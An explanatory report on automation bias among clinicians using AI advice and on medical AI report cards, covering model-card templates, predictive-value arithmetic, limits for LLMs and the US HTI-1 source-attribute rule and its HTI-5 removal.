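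Clinicians' adherence to AI advice can't show a benefit unless researchers report it separately for right and wrong advice, as Spitzer and colleagues did with radiologists. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained many errors.

Time spent per case is also an ambiguous measure. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 barely changed 50 physicians' scores, those with access spent 519 seconds per case and the others spent 565. That difference could be due to chance. Even a reliable difference could mean either that the advice was useful or that doctors had stopped checking it. In another experiment that Chanda and colleagues cite, heat maps made radiologists defer more quickly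 to both right and wrong diagnoses.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

A common proposal is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this by having some participants decide first and showing others the AI's advice from the start. The second group then reconsidered each case with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups.

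The researchers still recommend deciding before seeing the advice, because seeing it first tended to increase the share of participants who were deferential. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among physicians who read written explanations. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of format and order, with only about 19 in each, so 19 points is about four physicians.

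Answering before seeing the advice doesn't reliably protect doctors from a convincing argument. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, yet they often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the LLM's wrong one. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have made this less frequent.

Committing first also can't help when the doctor and the tool make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which AI advice sometimes matched a pathologist's wrong estimate of the percentage of tumour in a sample. The match reinforced the error, an effect the experimenters call "false confirmation". Surprisingly, time pressure weakened this effect. The two reliance measures don't count these shared mistakes.

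The 20-hour course in the Pakistani trial was not enough to protect physicians from flawed advice, though training might make them more critical. Considering evidence for and against a diagnosis was not enough either. The trial scored physicians partly on how well they judged supporting and opposing evidence, and those given flawed advice still scored lower overall. A tool that presents the opposing evidence itself might do better. Xu, Hu and colleagues propose showing conflicting features when the doctor disagrees with the AI, but they did not test this.

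A more radical option is to stop giving advice before the decision. The doctor and the model each make a judgement without seeing the other's, and a fixed rule combines the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that independent aggregation improves accuracy. Its data include judgements by 37 dermatologists on whether to biopsy a skin lesion, with a model that was right 83% of the time. Because the doctor sees no explanation before deciding, it can't persuade her, but she also can't use it to find an error. The method suits a yes-or-no decision about a biopsy better than a long list of possible diagnoses.

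Showing uncertainty has the most direct support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating based on the average from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (1.4 to 13.9).

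The warning came from other models, which may be why it worked better than the classifier's own confidence figure seems to have worked for lay people. But a researcher planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, and those models may have caught them more easily than they would catch ChatGPT's own errors, which they might share. The benefit could be smaller with ChatGPT's own errors, and a green light on a shared error could make a doctor less careful.

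Qazi and colleagues' trial also tested the benchmark figure, which is the kind of information a report card provides, together with the traffic light, which is about the individual case. So the result doesn't show whether physicians would have done better with the benchmark figure alone.

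## What a report card contains and how to read one

Qazi and colleagues showed physicians a single benchmark figure. A full report card also lists who measured such a figure, on which patients and for what purpose.

### From model cards to clinical templates

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. They were concerned about errors that people had discovered only after a system was in use, such as when MIT graduate student Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. They wanted developers to report results for separate groups and for combinations of groups, because good averages for women and for older people can hide poor results for older women. They also included a section on out-of-scope uses, inspired by the warning labels on food and toys.

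A version for clinicians grew out of a question at Duke University about a model that predicts, at admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. The team that built the model wanted it to prompt early discussions about goals of care, but someone asked whether doctors could also use it to choose patients for intensive care. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) illustrate the danger with an older pneumonia model, which gave patients with asthma a low risk of death because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that treated these patients less intensively because of the low score would have withheld the care that kept them alive.

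The Duke team included a warning against this use in the mortality model's one-page fact sheet, which appears in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict In-Hospital Mortality of Adults at Time of Admission*. Sendak and colleagues then proposed a general one-page "Model Facts" label, using a sepsis model as the example. They wrote that the label's structure needed rigorous testing, and they did not intend hospitals to adopt it immediately.

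The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and software companies, designed its card largely for purchasing. In *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025), CHAI complains that hospital committees often have to work from highly technical material or marketing presentations. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* reports that CHAI released a draft card in October 2024 and an open version in January 2025. Developers can now publish completed cards in a public registry, although the registry's *Applied Model Card* page still describes the template as a draft.

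Radiotherapy has a much longer template. Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues (2026), in *AID-RT*, agreed on 198 fields, 131 of them required. Many cover details that general templates omit, such as scanner settings and the patient's position during the scan. A completed card can exceed ten pages, which may suit a physicist installing the model but not a doctor between patients. Barragán-Montero and colleagues acknowledge the risk of information overload and suggest layered formats that show each reader the most relevant information first.

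### Who filled in the card

A developer that completes a card is describing its own product. CHAI (2024) states in the instructions for its draft template that the card does not replace an independent evaluation, although developers may include the results of one. Hospitals that build their own tools can also write cards, as Duke does for its machine learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*.

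AID-RT separates "evaluation", a general test of the model, from "commissioning", a test in one clinic on its own data. Barragán-Montero and colleagues expect vendors to supply the technical details and clinical teams to complete the evaluation and commissioning sections. Those two sections can be repeated for every dataset or hospital, so one card may contain results from a vendor and several clinics. A reader needs to know who produced each figure and when, which the name at the top of the card doesn't show.

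CHAI calls a test "external" if it uses a different population from the one that supplied the training data. The developer can run such a test itself, so an external test may not be independent. A "local" test uses data from the same hospital or health system. A doctor who wants to know whether a tool works on her ward needs the local result, while a purchasing committee worried about a vendor's incentives needs a test that someone other than the vendor ran.

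### The 31 source attributes

The most detailed official list comes from the United States. From January 2025, federal certification rules required developers of electronic health record software to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied with it. ONC (2024), the federal office for health IT, explains them in a guide for developers. They fall into nine groups:

| Group | Items | What a reader can judge | Items a developer could leave blank |
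|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and output | 4 | Whom to contact, and what the score or label means | 0 |
| Purpose | 4 | Whether the tool suits this patient, user and decision | 0 |
| Out-of-scope uses and known risks | 2 | When to disregard the tool | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Whether the tool learned from similar patients | 0 |
| Fairness process | 2 | What the developer did to reduce bias | 0 |
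| External validation process | 4 | Who tested the tool elsewhere, and how | 4 |
| Performance | 5 | How accurate the tool is, and whether it improves outcomes | 3 |
| Monitoring and local results | 4 | Whether the tool works in this hospital | 2 |
| Updates and corrections | 2 | Whether the figures are likely to stay current | 2 |

Developers could leave 11 of the 31 fields blank if they noted in the software that the information was unavailable. Nine of those 11 concern tests on outside data, results in the local hospital or effects on patients' health. A developer could therefore meet the requirements while reporting accuracy only on data from the same source as the training data. ONC also set no minimum accuracy and did not specify which measures of validity or fairness to use, so two complete cards could still be hard to compare.

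Duke has added fields to its label to match this list, as the Duke Institute for Health Innovation explains in *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC encouraged clinicians to say to their hospital's leaders and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" Each hospital could decide which of its staff had access to them.

### What each field can and cannot tell a reader

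CHAI's draft includes a completed card for Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, which flags head CT scans that may show bleeding inside the skull so that a radiologist can read them sooner. CHAI noted that it was still checking the card against its own instructions. The card shows that the fields can be useful but can also mislead.

The intended and out-of-scope uses help a doctor decide whether to consult the tool at all. According to the warnings on Duke's sepsis label, clinicians should not use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. Aidoc's entry for out-of-scope uses restricts the tool to triage by appropriately trained specialists, and another field limits it to adults and to scans without contrast dye. A radiologist can't tell from these entries whether the tool works on patients who have just had brain surgery, and she shouldn't take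 the lack of a warning as evidence that it does.

A hospital can use the training population to judge whether the model learned from patients like its own. Aidoc reports more than 10,000 scans from urban and rural sites, academic centres and community hospitals, but gives no breakdown. This variety is encouraging, though a small group may still have contributed very few scans. Readers also need to know who decided the right answers during training. AID-RT has a required field for this, because specialists may outline the same tumour differently and a model learns whichever convention its trainers used.

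The validation setting affects how far the accuracy figures apply elsewhere. CHAI calls a test "internal" if the data come from the same population as the training data. A model that had learned to associate a portable X-ray machine with pneumonia could do well in an internal test, because the same hospital would still use that machine for its sickest patients. It might do much worse in a hospital that uses the machine for everyone. Aidoc describes its test as a retrospective, blinded study of 220 scans from five US sites. Aidoc does not state in the entry whether those sites also supplied training scans, but the entry links to a description of the methods.

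Accuracy figures help a doctor decide how much weight to give an alert or its absence. Aidoc's tool flagged 96.15% of the scans with bleeding (its sensitivity) and left 94.83% of the scans without bleeding unflagged (its specificity). The card includes confidence intervals, which show that the true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 90% and 99%.

A figure on a report card may measure less than its heading suggests. Under "Safety and Reliability", Aidoc reports that the tool sent a notification in 33.5 seconds on average, compared with 267.6 seconds for an earlier device. This measures speed, and only for scans that the tool flagged correctly. The card describes the difference as time saved over standard care, but the comparison was with the earlier device.

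Results by subgroup can warn a clinician that a tool is less reliable for some patients. Aidoc found no statistically significant differences by age, gender or location. It had no data on race, yet the entry for known biases is "None". The published percentages are consistent with a test of 104 scans with bleeding and 116 without. If half of the 104 came from women and the tool flagged 50 of those 52, its true sensitivity for women could be from about 87% to nearly 100%. A test of this size could easily miss a difference that matters to patients. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reporting results for combinations of groups, which would be smaller still, so a developer needs a much larger test to report them usefully.

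A list of known risks helps a hospital plan for failures. Aidoc mentions that radiologists who are used to the tool may work more slowly when it is unavailable, so a department might want to practise without it. But a developer can list only the risks it knows about, and a new product may have a short list because few people have used it.

Finally, a reader should check that the version on the card matches the installed software. CHAI recommends a new card when the intended uses change, someone discovers a new risk, the main results change significantly, or the developer changes how it builds or trains the model. It also advises users to ask for an updated card every year. AID-RT gives the card a version number separate from the model's, so a reader can distinguish a new model from a newly discovered limitation of the old one.

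### Why the same alert can be right 30% or 7.5% of the time

A doctor who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be true. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the condition is as well as on the tool's sensitivity and specificity:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Suppose a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The developer tested it in an emergency department where 5% of patients had sepsis, and a hospital installs it on a surgical ward where 1% do. For every 1,000 patients in each place:

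| | Emergency department (5%) | Surgical ward (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 10 |
| True alerts (80% of these) | 40 | 8 |
| Patients without sepsis | 950 | 990 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 95 | 99 |
| All alerts | 135 | 107 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 40 ÷ 135 = 29.6% | 8 ÷ 107 = 7.5% |

The emergency doctor gets between two and three false alerts for each true one, while the ward doctor gets about twelve. If the card gives only the developer's figure of 30%, the ward doctor may start antibiotics for many patients who don't need them. After a few weeks of false alarms, she may begin ignoring the alerts, including the true ones.

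If the card gives only sensitivity and specificity, the clinician may misread "90% specificity" as a 90% chance that an alert is true. To calculate that chance, she also needs the prevalence of sepsis on her ward. The hospital could instead check the last 200 alerts there and count how many of the patients had sepsis. This would be more reliable than the calculation, because sensitivity and specificity can also differ between wards. For example, patients on her ward may have earlier and milder sepsis, which is harder to detect.

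The lack of an alert is also easy to misread. On the ward, only 2 of the 893 patients without an alert have sepsis, but those 2 are a fifth of the ward's patients with sepsis. The tool misses the same fraction in the emergency department.

Many cards summarise accuracy as the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Sendak and colleagues point out that the AUC does not account for prevalence and gives no useful guidance to a clinician who has just received an alert. The tool could have the same AUC in the emergency department and on the ward despite their very different rates of false alarms. In the interview study *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, participants suggested explaining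 tools to clinicians in familiar statistical terms such as false positives.

Aidoc's card has the same gap. It lists positive predictive value as one of the study's measures but doesn't give the result. In the test, 104 of 220 scans showed bleeding, and 100 of the 106 flagged scans (about 94%) were true positives. In a hospital where 10% of head scans show bleeding, only about 67% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. This may be acceptable for a tool that only changes the order in which radiologists read scans, since a false flag wastes a little time. It would be a more serious problem if a doctor used the flag as a diagnosis.

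### Why large language models strain the form

A sepsis alert does one job, so a developer can test that job and report the result. An LLM can suggest a diagnosis, check a drug dose and draft a discharge letter, and it may do one of these well and another badly. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, note that people use LLMs for tasks the models were not specifically trained for. Their guideline is a checklist for research papers, but it covers many of the details an LLM's report card would need.

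CHAI avoids part of the problem by limiting its card to tools with a stated health use. It excludes general foundation models, the large models on which companies build their products. This limit works for a product that only summarises discharge notes. But the "intended use" of a chatbot that answers any clinical question is so broad that a doctor could infer little from one accuracy figure about how well it will answer their next question.

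An LLM's accuracy also depends on the prompt, and most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested did worse when asked to reason step by step. A score therefore applies to a model combined with the prompt used to test it. In a clinical product, the company writes part of the prompt and the doctor writes the rest, in words the company can't know in advance. Gallifant and colleagues ask researchers to report how they designed their prompts, what settings they used to generate text and how consistent the outputs were. A card could include the same details, plus results for several ways of asking the same question.

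A hospital needs to know which version of a model was tested, and when, to tell whether a published result applies to the model its doctors are using. A company that uses a model through an API may switch to a newer one while its own product keeps the same name. CHAI treats a change of foundation model as a reason to issue a new card. For closed models, Gallifant and colleagues also ask for the test date.

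Even a current benchmark score may not reflect how well a tool performs the local task. In Savage and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did far better on exam questions than on the harder journal cases. A card that quoted only the exam score would be accurate, but it would lead a doctor who uses the tool mainly for puzzling cases to expect too much. Gallifant and colleagues ask researchers who evaluate an LLM to explain how their measures relate to the task it will perform in practice.

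Free text is hard to score. Gallifant and colleagues warn that most automatic measures reward similarity to a reference text and may miss false statements or omissions. For example, "the scan shows an embolism" and "the scan shows no embolism" differ by one word, so a measure of overlapping words would rate them very similar.

Barragán-Montero and colleagues leave open how well their template will suit foundation models. They suggest that some of its fields, such as scan settings, may become unnecessary if a model can handle a wide range of images. The evaluation section would then matter more, because a hospital could no longer judge whether a model suits it by comparing its scanner with those used in training.

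An exception for LLMs in the US source attributes could confuse clinicians. If an LLM took only free text as input, the developer could state that variables for race, ethnicity, language and several other characteristics were not in its training data. A doctor might conclude from this that a patient's race can't affect the output, even though clinical notes often mention race in ordinary sentences. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature in two LLMs that responded to such phrases in hospital discharge summaries.

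### What the templates omit about displayed reasoning

None of these templates has a field for the measured faithfulness of the reasoning that clinicians see. Mitchell and colleagues mention interpretability methods only as an optional addition. Duke's label describes in general how the model calculates its risk score, but doesn't cover individual explanations. ONC required developers to consider "intelligibility" when analysing a tool's risks, but none of the 31 attributes is a test of explanations.

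CHAI's template has a field for transparency mechanisms, such as heat maps and confidence indicators. Aidoc's entry in that field includes "Explainability and transparency by design" but gives no result to support it. AID-RT has a field for explainability methods, and its evaluation section can include "explainability insights". In both templates, a developer could state that a tool provides explanations without testing whether they are correct.

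Clinical soundness has slightly better coverage. In their checklist, Gallifant and colleagues ask researchers to report how accurate generated text is and what types of error it contains, for tasks such as answering questions at length. Researchers could report the same for displayed reasoning, but the checklist doesn't mention reasoning separately from the answer.

The tests described earlier could supply such entries. For faithfulness, a card might report that adding a wrong referral diagnosis to 200 old cases changed the tool's advice in 40, and that the displayed reasoning mentioned the referral in 10 of those 40. For soundness, it could give the share of rationales with errors, separately for right and wrong answers, so that a doctor could judge how strongly an error suggests a wrong answer. Both entries would have to state whether the developer tested the raw chain of thought, a summary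 or a rationale written after the answer, and would need updating whenever the display changed.

Even with these additions, a card would describe how the tool behaves across many cases and could not explain one output. Suppose the sepsis alert sounds for a patient the day after an operation, and the card lists temperature, heart rate and white blood cell count among the inputs. Surgery can raise all three without infection. The doctor can't learn from the card which of them set off the alert, but she can use the list to choose which entries to check. If she finds that someone typed a heart rate of 181 instead of 81, she can correct it and see whether the alert clears.

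## Report cards in practice: completeness, use and the US disclosure rule

A report card can help only if the developer fills it in properly and somebody reads it. From the start of 2025, the United States required developers of certified health record software to supply this information for their predictive tools, in the form of 31 source attributes. ONC has since withdrawn the requirement, effective 28 December 2026, partly because it knew of no public evidence that anyone had used the information.

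### Gaps in what developers report

A review of AI studies in ophthalmology found that they reported between 39% and 87% of the parameters the reviewers examined. Even a study or report card with a high percentage can omit the most important information. A developer that completed 27 of the 31 source attributes would also score 87%, but the four empty fields could be the ones about external validation, which the US rules allowed developers to leave blank. A hospital then couldn't tell from the card whether anyone had tested the tool on patients from elsewhere.

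Hospitals have also complained about missing information. In August 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. The California Department of Justice (2026) summarised the hospitals' answers in a letter opposing ONC's plan to withdraw the requirement. Many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models and said that vendors often treated important details as proprietary. Some hospitals removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

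The letter doesn't give the number of hospitals, and the inquiry began more than two years before the source attributes came into use. The letter is evidence that hospitals lacked information, but not that cards supplied it. Cards written by vendors would also leave hospitals relying on the vendor's assessment.

One of the letter's examples is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it was far less likely to choose Black patients. The algorithm used healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need, and Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care. A doctor who saw only the final recommendation could not have known this, but a purchasing committee could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need if a card had stated that the algorithm "predicts healthcare costs".

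The problem in the letter's example from the University of California San Francisco is harder to detect with a report card. An algorithm there identified patients who might miss appointments so that clinics could double-book those slots, and clinics ended up double-booking poorer and marginalised patients more often than others. A high accuracy figure on a card would not have revealed this, because accurate predictions can still lead a clinic to give some patients worse service.

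### Whether people want cards, and whether cards change their decisions

CHAI collected more than 150 responses from its members in March 2025. According to the California Department of Justice, about 90% rated AI transparency as important. But the members include technology companies and academics as well as health systems, and all had joined an organisation that promotes report cards. People can also call information important without reading it. CHAI has introduced its cards in 36 health systems, but the letter does not include figures on how many people there use them.

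The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records, gave ONC a very different picture in April 2025. It said that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes. Both accounts could be true, because a doctor may want her hospital to examine a tool's data and test results without wanting to read them herself between patients. Developers know their customers well, but they also had to pay to produce the information, so they had a financial reason to play down its value.

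Research presented at a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) webcast in January 2026 found that labels were associated with higher trust among patients. This does not show that labels affect clinicians. Higher trust is also not necessarily a benefit, because a good label should raise trust in accurate tools and lower it in inaccurate ones.

The closest evidence for clinicians is Qazi and colleagues' trial, but it can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's benchmark figure from that of the traffic lights.

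No trial appears to have given clinicians both a full report card and displayed reasoning. A doctor who has read that four in ten of a tool's embolism suggestions are false alarms might check its reasoning more carefully. But a card with good overall results might make her more willing to accept persuasive reasoning for a wrong answer. A trial with four groups (neither, card only, reasoning only, and both) could measure these effects if each group received both correct and incorrect advice.

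### How the US requirement began and ended

ONC introduced the source attributes in its Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability rule (HTI-1) and removed them in the HTI-5 final rule.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | ONC proposed the source attributes |
| December 2023 | ONC finalised HTI-1 |
| January 2025 | Software with the source attributes began to come into use |
| 29 December 2025 | ONC published its proposal to remove them |
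| 27 February 2026 | Public comments closed |
| 28 October 2026 | ONC published the final HTI-5 rule |
| 28 December 2026 | The removal takes effect |

The US government published HTI-1 in its official journal, the Federal Register (2024), on 9 January 2024. The rule applied to predictive tools and "evidence-based" ones, such as reminders built from a clinical guideline. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains, disclose publicly how they did so.

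Certification is voluntary, but health care providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The rule therefore reached almost every US hospital, but it covered only the tools that developers of certified software supplied as part of their products. If a doctor used another company's chatbot in a web browser, the rule did not require that company to provide a card.

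In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, stated that one of the revisions would "fully remove" the AI model card requirements. The proposal received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

ONC then retreated from much of its original plan, as Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. The final version removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. ONC kept the privacy and security criteria, for example, and gave hospitals until 2030 to move away from an older format for sending patient summaries. But according to the National Law Review, it ended the duties to support source attributes, to let users see and edit them, and to manage the risks of predictive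 tools.

The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule and was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

### ONC's reasons and the replies

Some of the reasons ONC gave for its proposal in the Federal Register (2025) were unrelated to whether the cards worked. When ONC finalised HTI-1, it cited two executive orders, one on racial equity and one on safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and ordered agencies to review the rules that followed from the AI order. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the source attributes more than six months before the AI order was issued, but noted that many of its assumptions and goals had been similar to the order's. ONC might therefore have proposed removing the requirement even if hospitals had been using the cards every day.

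The California Department of Justice replied, citing court rulings, that an executive order does not excuse an agency from justifying its decision. It then answered the agency's other arguments.

ONC cited the EHR Association's claim that most clinical users lack the time or background to use source attributes. It added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one, or that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. California's attorney general responded that providers had told his office that getting clear and comprehensive information from vendors was important. He argued that ONC should improve the cards if some found them hard to use.

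This reply is only partly convincing. Providers who say they want information have not shown that they used what they got. Hospitals had two months to send ONC comments and could have described a case in which a card changed a decision. The attorney general's letter contains no such case, although his office had been questioning hospitals about these tools for more than three years.

In 2024, ONC estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis detection alone. By the end of 2025 it had found no evidence of this and concluded that its assumption had been wrong. But the software had been in use for less than a year. Hospitals would have needed time to read the cards, change their sepsis tools and treat enough patients to see a difference, and researchers would have needed more time to publish the results.

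Developers of certified software objected that ONC imposed strict requirements on them but not on the many other technology companies that sell similar tools. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal authority to treat them all alike. The attorney general called the objection a "lowest common denominator" theory and argued that certification influences the whole industry because nearly all hospitals use certified products. The developers' concern was still reasonable, because a hospital comparing two tools might be put off by the known risks on one card and choose a competing tool with no disclosures.

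**Burden on innovation.** Developers told ONC that the requirements were costly and slowed their work. The attorney general replied that ONC had considered only the developers' side, and that hospitals are more likely to adopt tools they can trust. The government expects the final rule to save more than $1.5 billion, but that figure covers all the changes in HTI-5 and doesn't show how much the source attributes cost.

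TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. The association's members would have been the main users of the cards, so its request is weak evidence that hospitals valued them. It is weak because developers bore the direct cost of producing the information, and a hospital might want to keep a disclosure it rarely reads in case it needs it one day.

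### What low use would mean

ONC reported that it had no public evidence that people opened the source attributes, but it did not measure how often they did. People may never have used them, or may have used them regularly without anyone publishing data on it. The attorney general's reply contains no usage figures either.

ONC used such figures elsewhere in the same Federal Register notice to judge a feature that helps clinicians merge medication lists from other hospitals. Customers of Epic, a large record-software company, had used it to reconcile 66 million medications. Clinicians using Oracle's software had added about 491,000 outside medications a month and rejected 2.69 million, which suggests they were checking the entries. These numbers came from developers' test reports for 2024, the year before the source attributes came into use. A similar count of how often users opened a card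 would have tested ONC's claim directly.

HTI-5 makes such counts less likely because developers no longer have to submit plans for testing their software in real use and must report results only for certain interfaces that exchange data. Researchers who want to know whether clinicians read the cards will probably have to work with individual hospitals.

ONC's wording also combines activities that different people would do. According to the HIMSS fact sheet, only a limited group of users needed to be able to write or revise source attributes under HTI-1. Few bedside doctors are likely to have recorded or modified one, since their hospitals may not have given them permission, so it would be fairer to ask whether they had opened one.

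Even then, they may not have known where to look. ONC advised clinicians to ask for the card, but a doctor who has to ask is less likely to read it than one who sees its main points beside an alert.

Poor placement may explain low use, but nobody has shown that it does. Clinicians may also have ignored the cards because they found little useful in them, especially where developers had left out local results. A hospital could test this by showing half its doctors a link in a menu and the other half two lines beside the alert, such as the share of alerts that were true on their ward last month and the patients for whom the tool is unsuitable. If the second group made no better decisions about true and false alerts, placement would not have been the main problem.

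A low count of card openings may also be misleading because a card rarely changes. A doctor who has read that a sepsis tool is unsuitable after a patient's first episode doesn't need to read it again with every alert. Suppose a hospital's tool produces 20,000 alerts a year and users open its card only 12 times. If the 12 readers were the committee members who decided whether to switch the tool on, their reading affected all 20,000 alerts.

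ONC's own estimate of the benefits relied on this kind of use. It expected savings because hospitals would select more accurate tools. For example, if a committee compares two cards and chooses a tool with a sensitivity of 90% over one with 80%, the chosen tool will detect one more of every 10 patients with sepsis, even if no doctor on the ward sees the card. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, likewise describes the source attributes as a way for organisations to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

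The case for purchasers also has limits. ONC's statement covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses, so ONC had no public evidence that purchasers used the cards either. The source attributes covered tools supplied with a hospital's record system, so the hospital's choice was often whether to activate the tool. Few hospitals would replace a record system to get a better sepsis alert. A committee could still have used the card to keep a weak tool switched off or to require a local test before switching it on.

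The US rule provides little evidence about whether a well-designed card helps clinicians. ONC required developers to supply information but did not require hospitals to put it where doctors would see it, and it ended the requirement without measuring who had read the information. The rule does show that a legal duty to disclose will not by itself produce evidence of benefit, so a future rule would need to include a way of measuring use from the start.

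### What developers and hospitals still have to explain

Developers can keep offering source attributes after 28 December 2026, but certification no longer requires it. ONC argued that removing the requirements for some other features would do little harm because developers had already adopted those features widely. A section for family medical history, for example, is unlikely to disappear from record systems. That argument doesn't apply to source attributes, because ONC removed that requirement after seeing no sign that people used them. A developer that agrees with ONC has little reason to keep them up to date unless its customers ask.

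Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts. Hospital and clinician groups objected that this shifts the work of vetting AI onto them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Commenters also warned that developers might charge separately for features they had previously included. ONC answered that customers were probably already paying for these features, and that separate prices would make the cost clearer. It also expects developers to invest their savings in new technology rather than cut prices. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate for a full card, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

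Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use variables measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In 2024, ONC presented the decision-support requirements as a way to help clinicians comply with these nondiscrimination rules. Developers no longer have to supply the information, but the hospitals' duty continues.

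A list of variables would not be enough for an LLM, because it can respond to a mention of race in the notes. The California Department of Justice cites a study led by Cedars-Sinai in which two LLMs suggested medication for a patient with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case did not mention race, but left it out when the patient's race was stated. A hospital could check for such effects by running the same notes through the LLM with and without a mention of race, and repeating the unchanged notes as a control.

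The FDA's rules are another reason to explain individual recommendations. Under US law, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA publishes guidance on how it applies this condition.

Displayed reasoning may appear to meet the condition without meeting it. A doctor who checked every statement in trace A would have reviewed a basis for the recommendation, but not the basis the software used. That may be enough if regulators want her to be able to judge the advice herself, but not if they want her to know how the software reached it.

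Barbosa and colleagues noted that the EU AI Act does not specify a technique for explanation. Displayed reasoning could help users interpret a single output. But the Act also covers the system's limitations, and a developer that offered only a fluent rationale would not give users the error rates they need to understand them.

US requirements may change again. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, and the government could publish a proposal before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the proposal will include any new duty to disclose how a tool was built or how well it performs.
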